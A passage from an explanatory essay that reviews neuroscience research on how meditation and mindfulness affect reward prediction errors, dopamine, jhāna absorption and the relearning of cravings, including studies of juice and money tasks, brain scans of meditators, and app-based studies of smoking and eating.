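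The left putamen responded more to late juice than to juice on time in people who only received the breathing instruction and in those who took the control course, but not in those who took the mindfulness course. Results for missing juice went in the same direction but fell short of the usual statistical threshold. The mindfulness group also had a stronger response to the juice itself in the right insula, as the Zen meditators had. The putamen's response to the light did not differ between the groups, which suggests they had all learned that the light meant juice.

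Kirk and colleagues also scanned another 45 people playing a card game before and after the same two courses. Players saw a card numbered from 1 to 9 and guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower, winning or losing a dollar each time. Before training, activity in the left putamen followed the odds of winning in both groups. Afterwards it did so only in the control group. This extends the finding to money, and the scans before training make the design better than the juice experiment's. However, the analysis looked at how brain activity followed the odds when the first card appeared, which is a less direct measure of surprise at an outcome than the response to late juice.

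### What a smaller signal could mean

A smaller response to late juice doesn't mean that the juice was less rewarding. The pump delivered the same amount every time, and a reward can stay just as good while the prediction errors it produces shrink to zero, as with the cleaning robot's dust.

The difference may instead come from weaker prediction. Kirk and colleagues measured the gap between responses to late juice and on-time juice. The gap was narrower in the mindfulness group because their response to on-time juice had not faded with repetition as it had in the control group, and their response to late juice had not grown.

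A simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose the juice is worth 10 and there is no discounting. One person expects it at exactly six seconds and stops expecting it if it doesn't come then. Another has a vague expectation worth 5, which stays the same from the light until the juice arrives.

| Event | Error with a sharp prediction | Error with a flat prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The light comes on | +10 | +5 |
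| Juice arrives at 6 seconds | 0 | +5 |
| No juice at 6 seconds | −10 | 0 |
| Juice arrives at 10 seconds | +10 | +5 |

When two people get the same juice, the one with the flat prediction responds equally whether it arrives on time or late, and hardly reacts when it doesn't arrive. The mindfulness group showed roughly this pattern. Kirk and Montague similarly suggest that people who attend to the present may give future states the same value as the current one, which would leave them with "flat value functions". The later study describes this in terms of probability, proposing that mindful people hold several predictions at once without settling on any.

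The response to the light is a problem for this explanation. In the example, the flat prediction halves that response, yet Kirk and colleagues found no difference between their groups. With fewer than 20 people in each course, they could easily have missed one. The mindfulness group may also have learned that juice was coming without keeping close track of when.

Weaker learning is less likely, partly because the groups responded equally to the light. Another reason comes from *Brief mindfulness-based meditation enhances the speed of learning following positive prediction errors*, in which Golubickis, Tan and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 people to five minutes of either mindful breathing or a shape puzzle. The participants then learned by trial and error which Japanese character in each pair was more often correct. In the easiest pair, one character was correct 80% of the time and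 the other 20%.

Golubickis and colleagues estimated each group's learning rate, the share of a prediction error that a learner uses to correct its estimate (one half for the cleaning robot). After better-than-expected results, the learning rate was higher in the people who had done the breathing exercise. They were also more willing to sample both characters and more cautious about deciding. These effects followed five minutes of practice, so they may have little to do with the effects of ten years. Still, if mindfulness simply disabled learning from reward, we would expect the opposite. A fast learner can even end up with smaller errors, because its predictions become accurate sooner.

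Knytl and Opitz (2018), in *Meditation experience predicts negative reinforcement learning*, used a similar task with 35 people while recording electrical activity at the scalp. About a quarter of a second after feedback, the voltage differs between negative and positive feedback, and many researchers think dopamine contributes to this difference. The difference averaged 4.1 microvolts in non-meditators, 2.7 in novice meditators and 1.1 in experienced ones.

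The experienced meditators' signal was just over a quarter the size of the non-meditators', yet the groups did equally well on the final test overall. They differed in the balance between learning what to choose and learning what to avoid. When they had to avoid the worst character, non-meditators chose correctly on 64% of trials and experienced meditators on 55%. When they had to pick the best one, the meditators did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically reliable. People with more years of practice learned less from negative feedback, which might look like equanimity in some situations and failure to heed a warning in others.

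The meditators might also have paid less attention to the light in the juice task. The equal response in the visual cortex is stronger evidence against closed eyes than against a mild lack of interest, because a person can see a light clearly without caring what it predicts.

The interpretation closest to the Buddhist one is that meditators want rewards less. The juice task can hardly test this, because participants are given the juice and never have to choose it, work for it or turn it down. The money game does require effort, and the two groups performed equally in it. A better test would let people decide how much to work for a drink and then ask how much they enjoyed it. If meditators worked less for a drink they liked just as much, reduced wanting would be a much better explanation than prediction.

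None of these changes implies a duller or less pleasant life. *Neurocomputational training to boost reward learning and sensitivity in anhedonic individuals* compared a training programme unrelated to meditation with a sham version in people with a reduced capacity for pleasure. The real training reduced the response to prediction errors in part of the frontal lobes, and people with larger reductions reported a larger increase in positive feelings. That analysis was exploratory, and it concerned a different region from the putamen.

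On Schultz's account, however, someone whose brain responded less to positive prediction errors should feel less driven to seek better and better rewards, even if they enjoyed each one as much as before. Eight weeks of classes would then have weakened a mechanism that Schultz thinks takes enormous energy to resist. The juice experiment offers only limited support for this idea because it surprised people with late juice, which is no better than juice on time. To test the demand for "ever more", an experiment would have to surprise people with a larger or sweeter drink.

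### When the reward arrives

The results are harder to reconcile once people receive the reward. Kirk and colleagues write that mindfulness training enhanced the response to the juice itself, based on stronger activity in the insula. But activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on receipt was lower in the money game and in an earlier study that used the juice task.

*Mindfulness training modulates value signals in ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Kirk, Gu and colleagues, 2014) compared 17 people who had taken the mindfulness course with 16 who had taken the control course. When juice arrived, the mindfulness group had less activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and more in the front and middle of the left insula. Kirk, Gu and colleagues planned to publish the whole-brain results separately. The task, the courses and the size of the mindfulness group all match the 2019 paper,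 so the two papers probably describe largely the same people. If so, they don't independently confirm each other. Together they also suggest that "enhanced" is too simple a description, because the response to juice was stronger in one part of the brain and weaker in another.

This may mean that the participants tasted the juice more vividly and evaluated it less. That would fit Weber's report that his pleasures are keener and leave no longing behind. But people who valued the juice less could have produced the same scans. The participants said afterwards that they had enjoyed it, but the researchers did not report whether one group enjoyed it more, and scans of two regions with different functions can't show that.

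*Trait mindful attention is associated with greater real-time emotional benefits* reanalysed experiments in which people looked at pictures of nature, recalled happy memories or did aerobic exercise. Mood ratings tended to improve more in people who described themselves as more attentive in daily life. This makes it less likely that attentiveness dulls pleasure, but participants rated their own attention and had not necessarily meditated.

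Kirk, Gu and colleagues also found a change in the brain without a matching change in behaviour. They told 52 people that one of two companies was sponsoring their $300 payment, then showed them paintings beside the companies' logos. Before training, people rated paintings higher if they had appeared beside the sponsor's logo. After eight weeks this bias had disappeared among people in both the mindfulness and control courses, perhaps because they had done the task before. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was lower after mindfulness training, but the mindfulness group was no less influenced by the sponsor than the control group.

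### Measuring dopamine itself

A few researchers have measured dopamine more directly, using radioactive tracers. In *Increased dopamine tone during meditation-induced change of consciousness*, Kjaer and colleagues (2002) scanned a handful of men twice, once while they listened to speech with their eyes closed and once during Yoga Nidra, a guided practice of deep relaxation. The tracer attaches to the same receptors as dopamine, so less of it binds when the brain releases more dopamine. Binding in the lower striatum fell by 7.9% during meditation, from which the researchers estimated a 65% increase in dopamine release.

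All the participants reported less desire for action and more vivid imagery while meditating, but their gratification was no different from when they listened to speech. This doesn't fit well with the idea that dopamine is a pleasure chemical, and it shows that we can't infer from a rise in dopamine that a person wants to do more. The tracer averages over many minutes, so it cannot detect the brief bursts that are supposed to carry prediction errors. A high background level of dopamine could occur together with small bursts.

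The increase in dopamine is compatible with the replacement explanation, that meditation supplies the reward people once got elsewhere. But if that reward is supposed to be pleasure, the unchanged gratification is evidence against the explanation, at least for Yoga Nidra. People in jhāna describe something far more intense, so scans made during that state are better suited to testing it.

Newberg and colleagues measured dopamine transporter binding in 14 people before and after a seven-day retreat of silent prayer and contemplation. Binding was lower afterwards, according to the abstract that Medical Brief reprints. The transporter is a protein that clears dopamine from the gaps between cells, so less clearing might leave dopamine active for longer. People with larger changes also reported more self-transcendence, according to the publisher's announcement, *Spiritual retreats change feel-good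 chemical systems in the brain*. Newberg says in the announcement that his team does not know which aspects of the retreat were responsible. A quiet week away from work might have had some effect even without prayer.

Indirect measures of dopamine in meditators conflict. Knytl and Opitz take their meditators' small response to feedback as a sign of a permanently higher background level of dopamine. But they acknowledge that another team found that 27 experienced meditators blinked less at rest than 118 non-meditators, which suggests lower dopamine. Blinking is a plausible marker because, according to *The Effect of Mindfulness Meditation on Impulsivity and its Neurobiological Correlates*, drugs that boost dopamine generally make people and animals blink more and drugs that block it make them blink less. Knytl and Opitz reply that meditators may have low dopamine at rest and high dopamine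 when a task demands it, but they did not measure blinking at rest, so this remains a guess. The other team also found that an eight-week course made no difference to how often beginners blinked.

Direct evidence about dopamine may be slow to arrive. Yale Medicine's *Meditation and Synaptic Density* describes a tracer study for which Yale was recruiting 40 people with more than 5,000 hours of practice in 2025. That is a large group of very experienced meditators, but the study measures the density of connections between brain cells, not dopamine.

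### Who meditates, and who keeps going

Many of these studies compare people who already meditate with people who don't, so they can't show whether meditation caused the differences. *Rajyoga meditation induces grey matter volume changes* (Babu, Kadavigere and colleagues, 2020) compared 40 practitioners of an open-eyed Indian form of meditation with 40 matched non-meditators. The practitioners scored higher on a happiness questionnaire (132 to 118) and had more grey matter in several regions connected with reward. Despite the word "induces" in the title, the researchers scanned people who had already chosen to meditate, and happier people may be more likely to take up the practice.

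Babu and colleagues also found that practitioners with more hours of meditation had a larger ventral pallidum, a region involved in pleasure. Knytl and Opitz likewise argue that preexisting differences between people would not explain why the effects they found grow with practice. But such differences would explain it if people with certain kinds of brains were more likely to keep meditating. This matters particularly for the replacement explanation, because people who find meditation unrewarding tend to give it up. A sample of veterans will therefore consist largely of people who enjoy it, even if enjoyment has nothing to do with how practice weakens craving.

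Random assignment largely removes this problem, so the 2019 experiments are the best evidence that training changes these signals. But the juice group wasn't scanned before the course, and with so few people, the groups could have differed by chance from the start. The card-game result comes from a search of one small sphere in the putamen, which the researchers chose because of the juice result. This is a reasonable way to test a specific prediction, but it doesn't show what happened in the rest of the brain.

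The statistics in the Zen study are weaker. The group difference in the putamen survived correction for multiple tests only when Kirk and Montague confined the search to an area they had picked in advance, and the insula result had no such correction. A scan tests thousands of locations, so some will look different by luck. The putamen effect is more convincing because the 2019 study found it again in different people. But Kirk led both studies, Montague worked on both, and no independent group seems to have repeated the juice task in meditators.

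We cannot tell what a person was thinking or feeling from a difference in activity in one brain region, even a reliable one. The striatum becomes active when people anticipate losing money as well as winning it, so less activity there could mean less dread as easily as less desire. Kirk and Montague attribute the activity in the insula to awareness of breathing, but their participants were also tasting and swallowing juice. We would need the meditators' choices and ratings as well as their scans to say that they wanted the money less or enjoyed the juice more.

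The participants had also practised far less than Weber. Kirk and Montague required only three 20-minute sessions a week and one retreat of at least three days. At that rate, ten years comes to a little over 500 hours, compared with Weber's 20,000. The median in Knytl and Opitz's sample was 260 hours. In the art experiment, people on the eight-week course practised at home for about 13 minutes a day and attended between five and six of the eight classes on average, although the rules required seven. Yet a few dozen hours of training seem to have produced much the same result in the putamen as a decade of Zen. Either this change comes early and then levels off, or the juice task does not measure what changes in people like Weber over their later years of practice.

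## Does deep absorption provide a reward of its own?

Experiments with juice and money can show that meditators respond differently to ordinary rewards, but the replacement explanation is correct only if they also get reward from somewhere else. Jhāna, a state of deep absorption, is the obvious candidate because people who can enter it often describe its early stages as more pleasant than almost anything in ordinary life.

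### From rapture to equanimity

Meditators usually start by concentrating on the breath until their attention stays there, a stage they call access concentration. In *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*, Chapin compares the first jhāna, which comes next, to "a laser beam of intense tingly pleasurable electricity". The second and third are progressively more relaxed, and the fourth is more restful than pleasurable. In the formless states that follow, ordinary experience fades further and further, until the meditator is barely conscious in the last one.

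Brahinsky, Mago and colleagues (2024), in *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release*, interviewed ten people who had recently finished a ten-day jhāna retreat. One described a joy strong enough to power a whole city, which felt as if it were shattering their bones. Interviewees also talked a great deal about letting go. One person forms the intention to enter the first jhāna and then drops everything, including the intention. It feels like falling, and the first few times it was terrifying. (The retreat's teacher is one of the paper's authors, so the interviewees may have learned to describe their experiences in similar terms.)

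Teachers disagree about how deep the concentration has to be before a state counts as jhāna. Some expect the meditator to become absorbed in a light that appears in the mind, while others teach a shallower form that uses the breath and bodily feelings. Two people who report very different amounts of pleasure may therefore have been in different states.

### Jhāna in the scanner

*Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013) reports what it describes as the first brain recordings of jhāna. The participant was a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice. The researchers knew of no one else in the United States who had the training and was willing to take part. In the fMRI scanner he rested, concentrated on his breath, and then went through the second to fifth jhānas in order. He skipped the first because it makes his head move, and the scanner's memory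 ran out after the fifth.

The researchers were most interested in two regions. The nucleus accumbens is part of the lower striatum and responds to food, sex, music and money. The medial orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, tends to be more active the more people report enjoying a taste, smell or piece of music. Averaged over the four jhānas, the signal was 0.88% higher than at rest in the accumbens and 1.44% higher in the medial orbitofrontal cortex. The signal was lower than at rest in regions that handle sight, hearing and language.

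Hagerty and colleagues considered several ways in which the man might have produced these results without generating pleasure directly.

- He might simply have expected bliss, as people enjoy a wine more when they think it is expensive. The researchers thought expectation would affect only the cortex, and the accumbens lies below it.
- He might have been making small rhythmic movements, which can bring on ecstatic states. But regions that control and sense movement were less active than at rest.
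- He might have been remembering a happy occasion. But a remembered scene or song should engage the visual or auditory cortex, and both were less active too.

The evidence against movement as an explanation is fairly good, but the evidence against memory is weaker. People also remember and daydream while they rest, so a visual cortex that is less active than at rest could still be supporting a faint happy memory. Hagerty and colleagues recommend that future studies compare jhāna with recalling a happy event.

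The averages also hide large differences between the jhānas. Activity in the accumbens was highest in the second. It fell to about its resting level in the third, although the man compared that state to the bliss after sex, and was below rest by the fifth. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that he may have been running short of the relevant brain chemicals. But he always went through the states in the same order, so tiredness or a slow drift in the scanner's signal could also have produced this decline. The medial orbitofrontal cortex was most active in the fourth jhāna, which practitioners describe as less joyful than the second or third.

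He compared the first jhāna to continuous multiple orgasms and the second to unwrapping exactly the birthday present you most wanted, but activity in his reward regions rose only moderately. Hagerty and colleagues propose that a modest reward signal feels enormous when the rest of the cortex is quiet. He may also have overstated the pleasure, or activity in these regions may be a poor measure of it.

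*Intensive whole-brain 7T MRI case study of volitional control of brain activity* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) is a much more thorough study of another man, a 51-year-old meditation teacher. He went through the jhānas 27 times over five days in a scanner with a far stronger magnet, taking an average of eight and a half minutes to go from the first jhāna to the eighth. The researchers credit him with 23,110 hours of practice, but the figures they give, an hour a day for 25 years plus a year of retreat at 14 hours a day, add up to only about 14,000.

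The study did not use rest as a comparison because an experienced meditator may slip into meditation when told to do nothing. Instead, the meditator was asked to recall the past two weeks or count down from 10,000 in fives, but he reported slipping into meditative states anyway.

Yang and colleagues found distinctive patterns in many parts of the brain during jhāna, some of which varied with the meditator's ratings of attention, inner narration and the qualities of each jhāna. Because the study included 27 runs, these patterns are less likely to be flukes than patterns from a single run would be. They provide much less evidence about reward, because the study measured regional homogeneity, which is how closely activity at neighbouring points rises and falls together. The accumbens could become more synchronized without becoming more active, so this measure can't confirm Hagerty's result.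 The meditator rated joy, ease and equanimity, among other things, but not whether he wanted to stay in a state or return to it.

The scans give the replacement explanation some support, but it is limited. They suggest that at least one person can raise activity in his reward regions by concentrating. To show that this replaces other rewards, researchers would have to scan the same people in jhāna and while they waited for money or juice, preferably both before and after they learned to enter jhāna.

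### Does meditation release a blocked pleasure system?

It isn't obvious why concentrating on the breath should feel good. The psychologist Patricia Sharp has proposed that ordinary thinking suppresses pleasure and that meditation removes the suppression. Sharp (2013) defends the theory against critics in *Bridging the communication and cultural gap between the cognitive sciences*. The theory has four steps.

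1. Dopamine cells stop responding to a reward once it is predictable because certain cells in the accumbens learn to inhibit them.
2. The same thing happens with daydreams. Someone who notices a lottery ticket in his wallet imagines collecting the cheque, quitting his job and buying a yacht. Each high point sets off some dopamine, which makes the daydream more likely to come back.
3. After enough repetition the high points are predictable too. The pleasure goes but the habit stays, and because people's minds wander for much of the day, the inhibition is almost constant.
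4. Deep concentration breaks up the patterns of brain activity that carry these thoughts. The inhibition stops, the dopamine cells recover, and the meditator feels bliss.

This would explain why practitioners don't seem to build up a tolerance to the bliss. Drugs and money lose their effect as the brain learns to predict them, but in Sharp's account, a mind without its usual thoughts can't predict the bliss. The account would also change the replacement explanation. Craving would weaken because the thoughts that carry it had broken up, and the bliss would be another effect of the same change.

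However, the theory depends on dopamine producing pleasure, a disputed claim that Sharp acknowledges as such but leaves aside. In the Yoga Nidra study, dopamine rose but gratification did not. The third step also conflicts with the prediction-error formula, in which a fully predicted reward brings the error to zero, not below it. A familiar daydream should therefore leave dopamine cells firing at their normal rate. The theory also doesn't explain why bliss fades in the later jhānas, when there is presumably even less thinking to suppress it.

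Several commentators raised further objections. Candace Alcorta pointed out that brain scans of meditators show organized changes, whereas Sharp had proposed something close to random activity. Alcorta suggested that the bliss comes from the insula, which is overactive in rare epileptic seizures that feel ecstatic. Michael Spezio noted that many ordinary tasks quiet the brain's mind-wandering network without producing bliss. Eric Klinger looked again at a large survey that Sharp had cited as evidence that mind-wandering makes people unhappy. People's mood was sharply lower only when their minds wandered to something unpleasant, which was the case in about a quarter of mind-wandering episodes. When their minds wandered to something pleasant, they felt about as good as when their minds weren't wandering.

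Sharp conceded that the original paper had been too negative about daydreaming, and accepted that the insula might offer another explanation. To decide between the two explanations, Sharp suggested measuring dopamine and reported bliss in sessions that engage the insula to different degrees. Gary Weber, who co-wrote one of the friendlier commentaries, liked the theory's emphasis on stopping thought. That emphasis matches his own account of what happened to him, but his agreement isn't independent evidence for the mechanism.

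### A pleasure that people forget to use

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks standard models of reward have no good explanation for why Nick Cammarata often forgets to enter jhāna, even though he can do so at will. In the posts Alexander reproduces, Cammarata reports almost no bad effects and says jhāna cured his craving for pleasure "via surplus".

Alexander asks readers how far away a town with unlimited free food, sex, entertainment and good company would have to be before they went less than once a week. Most people would presumably put up with some travelling, but Cammarata can enter deep absorption without travelling at all.

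Other people's experiences vary. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Jhanas*, Alexander counts 21 readers who said they had experienced jhāna and seven who doubted that it was real as described. Benjamin Todd's teachers told him he had reached it, but he found it only "kinda nice". Chapin can reliably reach the fifth jhāna and finds the pleasure intense, but he got bored after a couple of months and noticed no change in his desire for sex or other pleasures. He compares it to a giant package of mental sour candy that comes in only a few flavours. An explanation therefore has to cover both people like Cammarata and people who lose interest in jhāna while their other desires stay the same.

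### What rats show about wanting and liking

The best evidence that pleasure and pursuit can occur separately comes from animals. Kent Berridge, Terry Robinson and their colleagues measure liking by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do.

Researchers used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the striatum of rats. The rats stopped feeding themselves and would have starved without help. But when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. In other experiments, mice with a mutation that gives them extra dopamine ran faster than other mice towards a sweet reward, but their faces showed no extra pleasure when they tasted it.

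Opioids, which include morphine and some chemicals the brain makes, can affect liking directly. When Berridge and colleagues injected an opioid drug into one small part of a rat's accumbens, the rat licked its lips more when it tasted sugar. In most of the rest of the accumbens, the same drug made rats eat more without making them like the food more.

These experiments show that an animal can react to a reward as if it were delicious and yet do nothing to obtain it, though a facial expression doesn't prove a conscious feeling. The experiments also make Hagerty's scans harder to interpret, because wanting and liking both involve the accumbens and, as Hagerty and colleagues acknowledge, fMRI can't separate its dopamine system from its opioid system.

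### Why doesn't jhāna become compulsive?

Jhāna may produce liking without wanting. A meditator would enjoy it but feel little pull to go back, like a rat that enjoys sugar placed in its mouth but doesn't seek it out. Researchers could test this by giving meditators a drug that blocks opioids. If jhāna became less blissful, that would suggest it uses the brain's liking system. They could then gauge wanting by measuring how much work meditators would do for another session.

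The comparison with rats is limited because rats without dopamine stop pursuing everything, while Cammarata has a job and a social life. If he lacks wanting, he lacks it specifically for jhāna. Opioids also tend to release dopamine indirectly, which is probably part of why heroin is so addictive. Jhāna would have to produce the pleasure without this dopamine release, and nobody has shown that it does.

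If jhāna is liked but not wanted, that is strong evidence against the pleasure reading, because an agent that ultimately seeks pleasant experience shouldn't leave an enormous, free and harmless pleasure unused. Cammarata might merely forget, as people forget to take medicine they want to take, but people rarely forget for long about something they find overwhelmingly pleasant, unless pleasure isn't what decides where their attention goes. Liking without wanting would also be a problem for the replacement explanation, because a reward that doesn't motivate people can't easily displace rewards that do.

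One of Alexander's readers suggested that jhāna stops being attractive because it is so reliable that it no longer surprises the brain. This might explain why the thrill wears off, but not why people stop entering jhāna. The cleaning robot's prediction errors also fall to zero, yet it keeps cleaning the room because it has learned that the room is valuable.

Cammarata's own explanation is satiation, which he illustrates with thirst. Satiation accounts for both his forgetting about jhāna and his reduced interest in sex, and it is the explanation most favorable to the pleasure reading. It would also support the replacement explanation, since jhāna would be meeting the need that other pleasures used to meet.

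But satiation normally wears off, and it is often specific to one reward. In a rat experiment that Sharp describes, males mated until they lost interest and their dopamine had returned to its starting level. When the experimenters introduced a new female, dopamine rose and mating began again. It would be surprising if bliss from meditation satiated a man's desire for sex when even sex with one partner doesn't satiate a rat's desire for another. Satiation also tends to make rewards less pleasant, as food is after a large meal. But one meditator quoted on Astral Codex Ten reports that after two hours of jhāna practice, touching fabric in a department store felt as intense as sex. A simple test would be to ask people like Cammarata to give up jhāna for several months. If their old cravings returned, satiation would look much more plausible. If the cravings stayed away, something more lasting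 than satiation must have caused the change.

Perhaps people avoid jhāna because it takes too much effort. Another reader proposed that the long preparation makes it resemble a slow-release drug, which is less addictive than an injection. This may well be true of beginners, and it would be mostly compatible with the view that people seek pleasure, since a pleasure seeker weighs pleasure against effort. But the explanation doesn't work for experts, because one reader can enter jhāna in a second or less, and the man in Hagerty's scanner needed 5 to 20 seconds to move from one jhāna to the next.

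Wanting jhāna can also prevent it. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, a meditator describes seeing a wave of pleasure approach and losing it by grasping for it. The interviewee who drops even the intention to enter jhāna is presumably avoiding this problem. An ordinary learning model predicts this shift from grasping to letting go quite well. Suppose a beginner expects a reward of 10 from grasping and gets nothing each time. With the cleaning robot's learning rate of one half, the value of grasping falls to 5 after one attempt and 2.5 after two, while the value of letting go rises each time it succeeds. Jhāna would then reinforce something after all, namely letting go.

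On this account, the training reading is true and explains why such an intense pleasure doesn't lead to compulsive pursuit. It could also explain why other cravings weaken, if people carry the habit of letting go into the rest of their lives. This would differ from replacement, because the meditator would be learning a skill whose effects could outlast the bliss. Chapin's unchanged desires show that the habit doesn't always carry over. Cause and effect may also run the other way. Another reader pointed out that in standard Buddhist theory, sensory desire has to subside before jhāna can begin, so people who enter it easily may already have had weak cravings.

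### How far can we trust the reports?

The puzzle would mostly disappear if jhāna were less pleasant than people say. Memories are unreliable, and some people enjoy having remarkable experiences to report. The moderate activity in Hagerty's scans is compatible with exaggeration. Alexander replies that we believe people who say that migraines hurt or that the drug MDMA feels wonderful, although we have only their word for it. This comparison reasonably supports the claim that jhāna is very pleasant, but it gives less support to claims that jhāna is ten or a hundred times better than sex, since nobody has a scale for measuring that. If the pleasure is modest, the fact that people neglect it is no evidence against the pleasure reading, but jhāna is also less likely to replace everything else.

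These reports also come from an unusual group. Cammarata told Asterisk that his baseline mood is unusually high, so he may have had less to gain from bliss, or less to escape from, than someone miserable. Stephen Zerfas, who says that jhānas aren't addictive, founded a company that aims to make them more accessible. People who found jhāna dull, or who practised for a year without reaching it, have little reason to write about it.

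The conduct of some meditation teachers suggests that access to a better pleasure isn't enough to remove sexual craving. Alexander notes that many well-known teachers have been involved in sex scandals, although most of them could presumably enter at least the first jhāna, and one had taught courses on it. This fits the Buddha's statement to Mahānāma that overcoming craving requires insight as well as the pleasure of jhāna.

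Warnings about becoming attached to jhāna are easier to find than reports of people who have. Buddhistdoor cautions that an emphasis on "bliss on demand" can distract people from the deeper purpose of practice. Sharp and several of the commentators warn against clinging to blissful states, and the Buddhist texts contain the same warning. Some readers describe a milder pull. One remembers thinking during his first jhāna that this was what he had needed so much, and the meditator who lost the wave by grasping at it evidently wanted it. Zerfas likes to bring jhāna into walks in the woods and evenings at home, and thinks people who have moved on from it are missing out. None of this amounts to compulsion. Hagerty and colleagues add that meditators report needing less effort over time to reach the same state, and that no one has reported withdrawal symptoms.

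So few people have been asked that even a fairly common problem could have gone unnoticed. If a proper survey found many people who neglected their work or families for jhāna, then jhāna would look like an ordinary powerful reward. That would support the replacement explanation, though Buddhist teachers would think these people had gone wrong. If the survey found almost none, even among people with a history of addiction, the case for pleasure without wanting would be much stronger.

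## Does craving fade because the brain relearns what things are worth?

Most people who try to lose a craving never get close to jhāna. They take an eight-week course or download an app, and some report wanting cigarettes or cake less. According to the relearning explanation, their craving falls because close attention corrects the brain's estimate of what these things are worth, so no greater pleasure has to replace them. The psychiatrist Judson Brewer has developed this account and tested it on smokers and overeaters.

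### How attention could lower a stored value

In *Self-Regulation Without Force*, Ludwig, Brown and Brewer (2020) describe a habit as a loop of trigger, behaviour and result. Someone eats cake when stressed and feels better, so the brain stores a high value for eating cake under stress. The stored value is quick to look up but slow to change. In their example, a child who goes to many birthday parties learns to associate cake with friends, games and presents. In middle age, the same person sees a cake at an office party and still wants it, although cake no longer brings them those things and now conflicts with a diet.

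Knowing that a habit is harmful does little to change this value, partly because people discount harm that is years away. Ludwig and colleagues therefore want people to notice what the habit is like while doing it and just afterwards. An overeater might notice feeling bloated and sluggish. One smoker who paid attention while smoking said that it "smells like stinky cheese and tastes like chemicals" (Taylor, Smith and Brewer, 2022, *App-Based Mindfulness Training Predicts Reductions in Smoking Behavior*).

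A simple learning rule describes what should happen next:

V ← V + α(r − V)

V is the stored value, r is the reward the person gets this time, and α (alpha) is the learning rate. The difference r − V is a prediction error like the cleaning robot's, but without a term for the next situation. Suppose a smoker's brain values a cigarette at 10, smoking one attentively gives a reward of only 2, and α is 0.3.

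| Attended cigarette | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | −8 | 7.6 |
| Second | 7.6 | −5.6 | 5.9 |
| Third | 5.9 | −3.9 | 4.7 |

The value falls fastest at the start, when the disappointment is greatest, and would eventually settle near 2. The smoker pays attention each time she smokes and wants the next cigarette a little less, without ever having to hold back.

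But someone who smokes a pack a day already has more than 7,000 chances a year to learn what a cigarette is worth. Ludwig and colleagues suggest that without attention, only the most obvious features of an experience, such as a sweet taste, count towards its value. A distracted smoker might register the relief and miss the smell, so r stays at 10 and there is nothing to correct. Attention would then work by changing r. It could also work by raising α, if the distracted smoker hardly registers the result.

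Attention will therefore lower a value only if people had mostly been overlooking the bad parts, which is plausible for smoke and for an overfull stomach. Ludwig and colleagues also count a person's goals as part of the reward. They cite research in which people enjoyed giving in to temptation less when it conflicted with their long-term goals, largely because of feelings such as guilt and regret. A dieter who pays attention to a slice of cake may therefore be learning about her own disapproval as well as about the cake.

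Ludwig and colleagues list seven points at which awareness can help. For example, people can notice what triggers a habit, or how unpleasant it is to hold back by force. The researchers expect the value the brain gives a behaviour to change only when people notice the results of the habit, of forced restraint or of a new behaviour they try instead.

### Fitting the rule to real cravings

*Awareness drives changes in reward value which predict eating behavior change* (Taylor, Moseley and colleagues, 2021) tested the account most directly. The researchers gave 64 women, most of them overweight, a mindful-eating app for eight weeks. When a woman had a craving, the app asked her to imagine eating her usual amount of the food and to notice how her body felt afterwards. She then rated whether her craving was stronger or weaker than before the exercise and chose whether to eat. If she ate, she rated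 how content she felt on a scale from −10 to +10, which the researchers used as r.

The researchers fitted the learning rule to the 33 women who had used the exercise at least ten times, leaving out one extreme case. As the women repeated the exercise, the estimated value of eating fell, and they chose to eat less often and ate smaller amounts. Among the 46 women who completed the final questionnaires, the average food craving score fell from 57 to 42.

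Taylor and colleagues then studied 1,119 members of the public who had started using the app on their own. The estimated value of eating fell again, but this time people did not eat less. The 1,044 who used the exercise fewer than ten times chose to eat slightly more often as they went on.

Craving ratings given during the exercise did not fall in either study. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the urge to eat may lag behind the change in value. Robinson and Berridge's work on addiction raises a more serious possibility, that the pull of a cue doesn't depend on liking, in which case finding a food disappointing would not weaken it. However, people rated whether the craving was stronger or weaker than a few moments earlier, so someone whose cravings became milder every week could have given the same answer each time.

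The smoking study by Taylor and colleagues used the same method with 108 people. At each craving, they could smoke attentively or "ride out" the urge with a short mindfulness exercise. The more they used the app, the less often they smoked, and the fall in the estimated value of smoking statistically accounted for the change. At the average learning rate of 0.13, it would take eight cigarettes instead of three to bring a value of 10 down to about 4.7.

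The researchers also modelled how values turn into choices:

P(smoke) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

Here V₁ is the value of smoking, V₂ is the value of riding out the urge, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks whichever is higher. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average starting values were 0.41 for smoking and 0.23 for riding it out, and the average β was 16.7. A smoker with exactly these numbers would smoke 95% of the time. If the value of smoking dropped to 0.23, or the value of riding it out rose to 0.41, that would fall to 50%. A small change in either value could therefore produce a large change in behaviour.

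Neither study had a control group. People who download an app to quit smoking may cut down anyway, as both papers acknowledge. (Brewer is a paid adviser to Sharecare, the company that owns the apps, but he had no access to the data in the eating study.)

A less obvious problem is that the researchers never asked participants how content they expected to feel after smoking. They claim that cigarettes turn out worse than the brain predicts, but they inferred the initial prediction by finding the number that best explained each person's choices. Smokers' actual contentment after smoking hardly changed during the study, so most of the fall in value comes from the gap between their fairly steady ratings and a high inferred starting point. It is also less impressive that the estimated values predict choices, since the researchers used those choices to estimate them. An improved version of the app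 could ask people before each cigarette how content they expect to be after it.

Two studies with control groups give the account only weak support. *Greater mindful eating practice is associated with better reversal learning* (Janssen, Duif and colleagues, 2018) compared an eight-week mindful-eating course with cooking classes in 65 healthy people. Reversal learning means noticing that something that used to turn out well now turns out badly, or the reverse, which is close to what Brewer thinks smokers need to do. People who practised mindful eating more were better at reversal learning, but diligent people might both practise more and do better on the task. *The effects of an 8-week mindful eating intervention on anticipatory reward responses* also used cooking classes as the comparison. The mindful-eating course did not change the striatum's response when people expected a reward, though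 the midbrain's response to food relative to money fell slightly.

### Does mindfulness training reduce craving?

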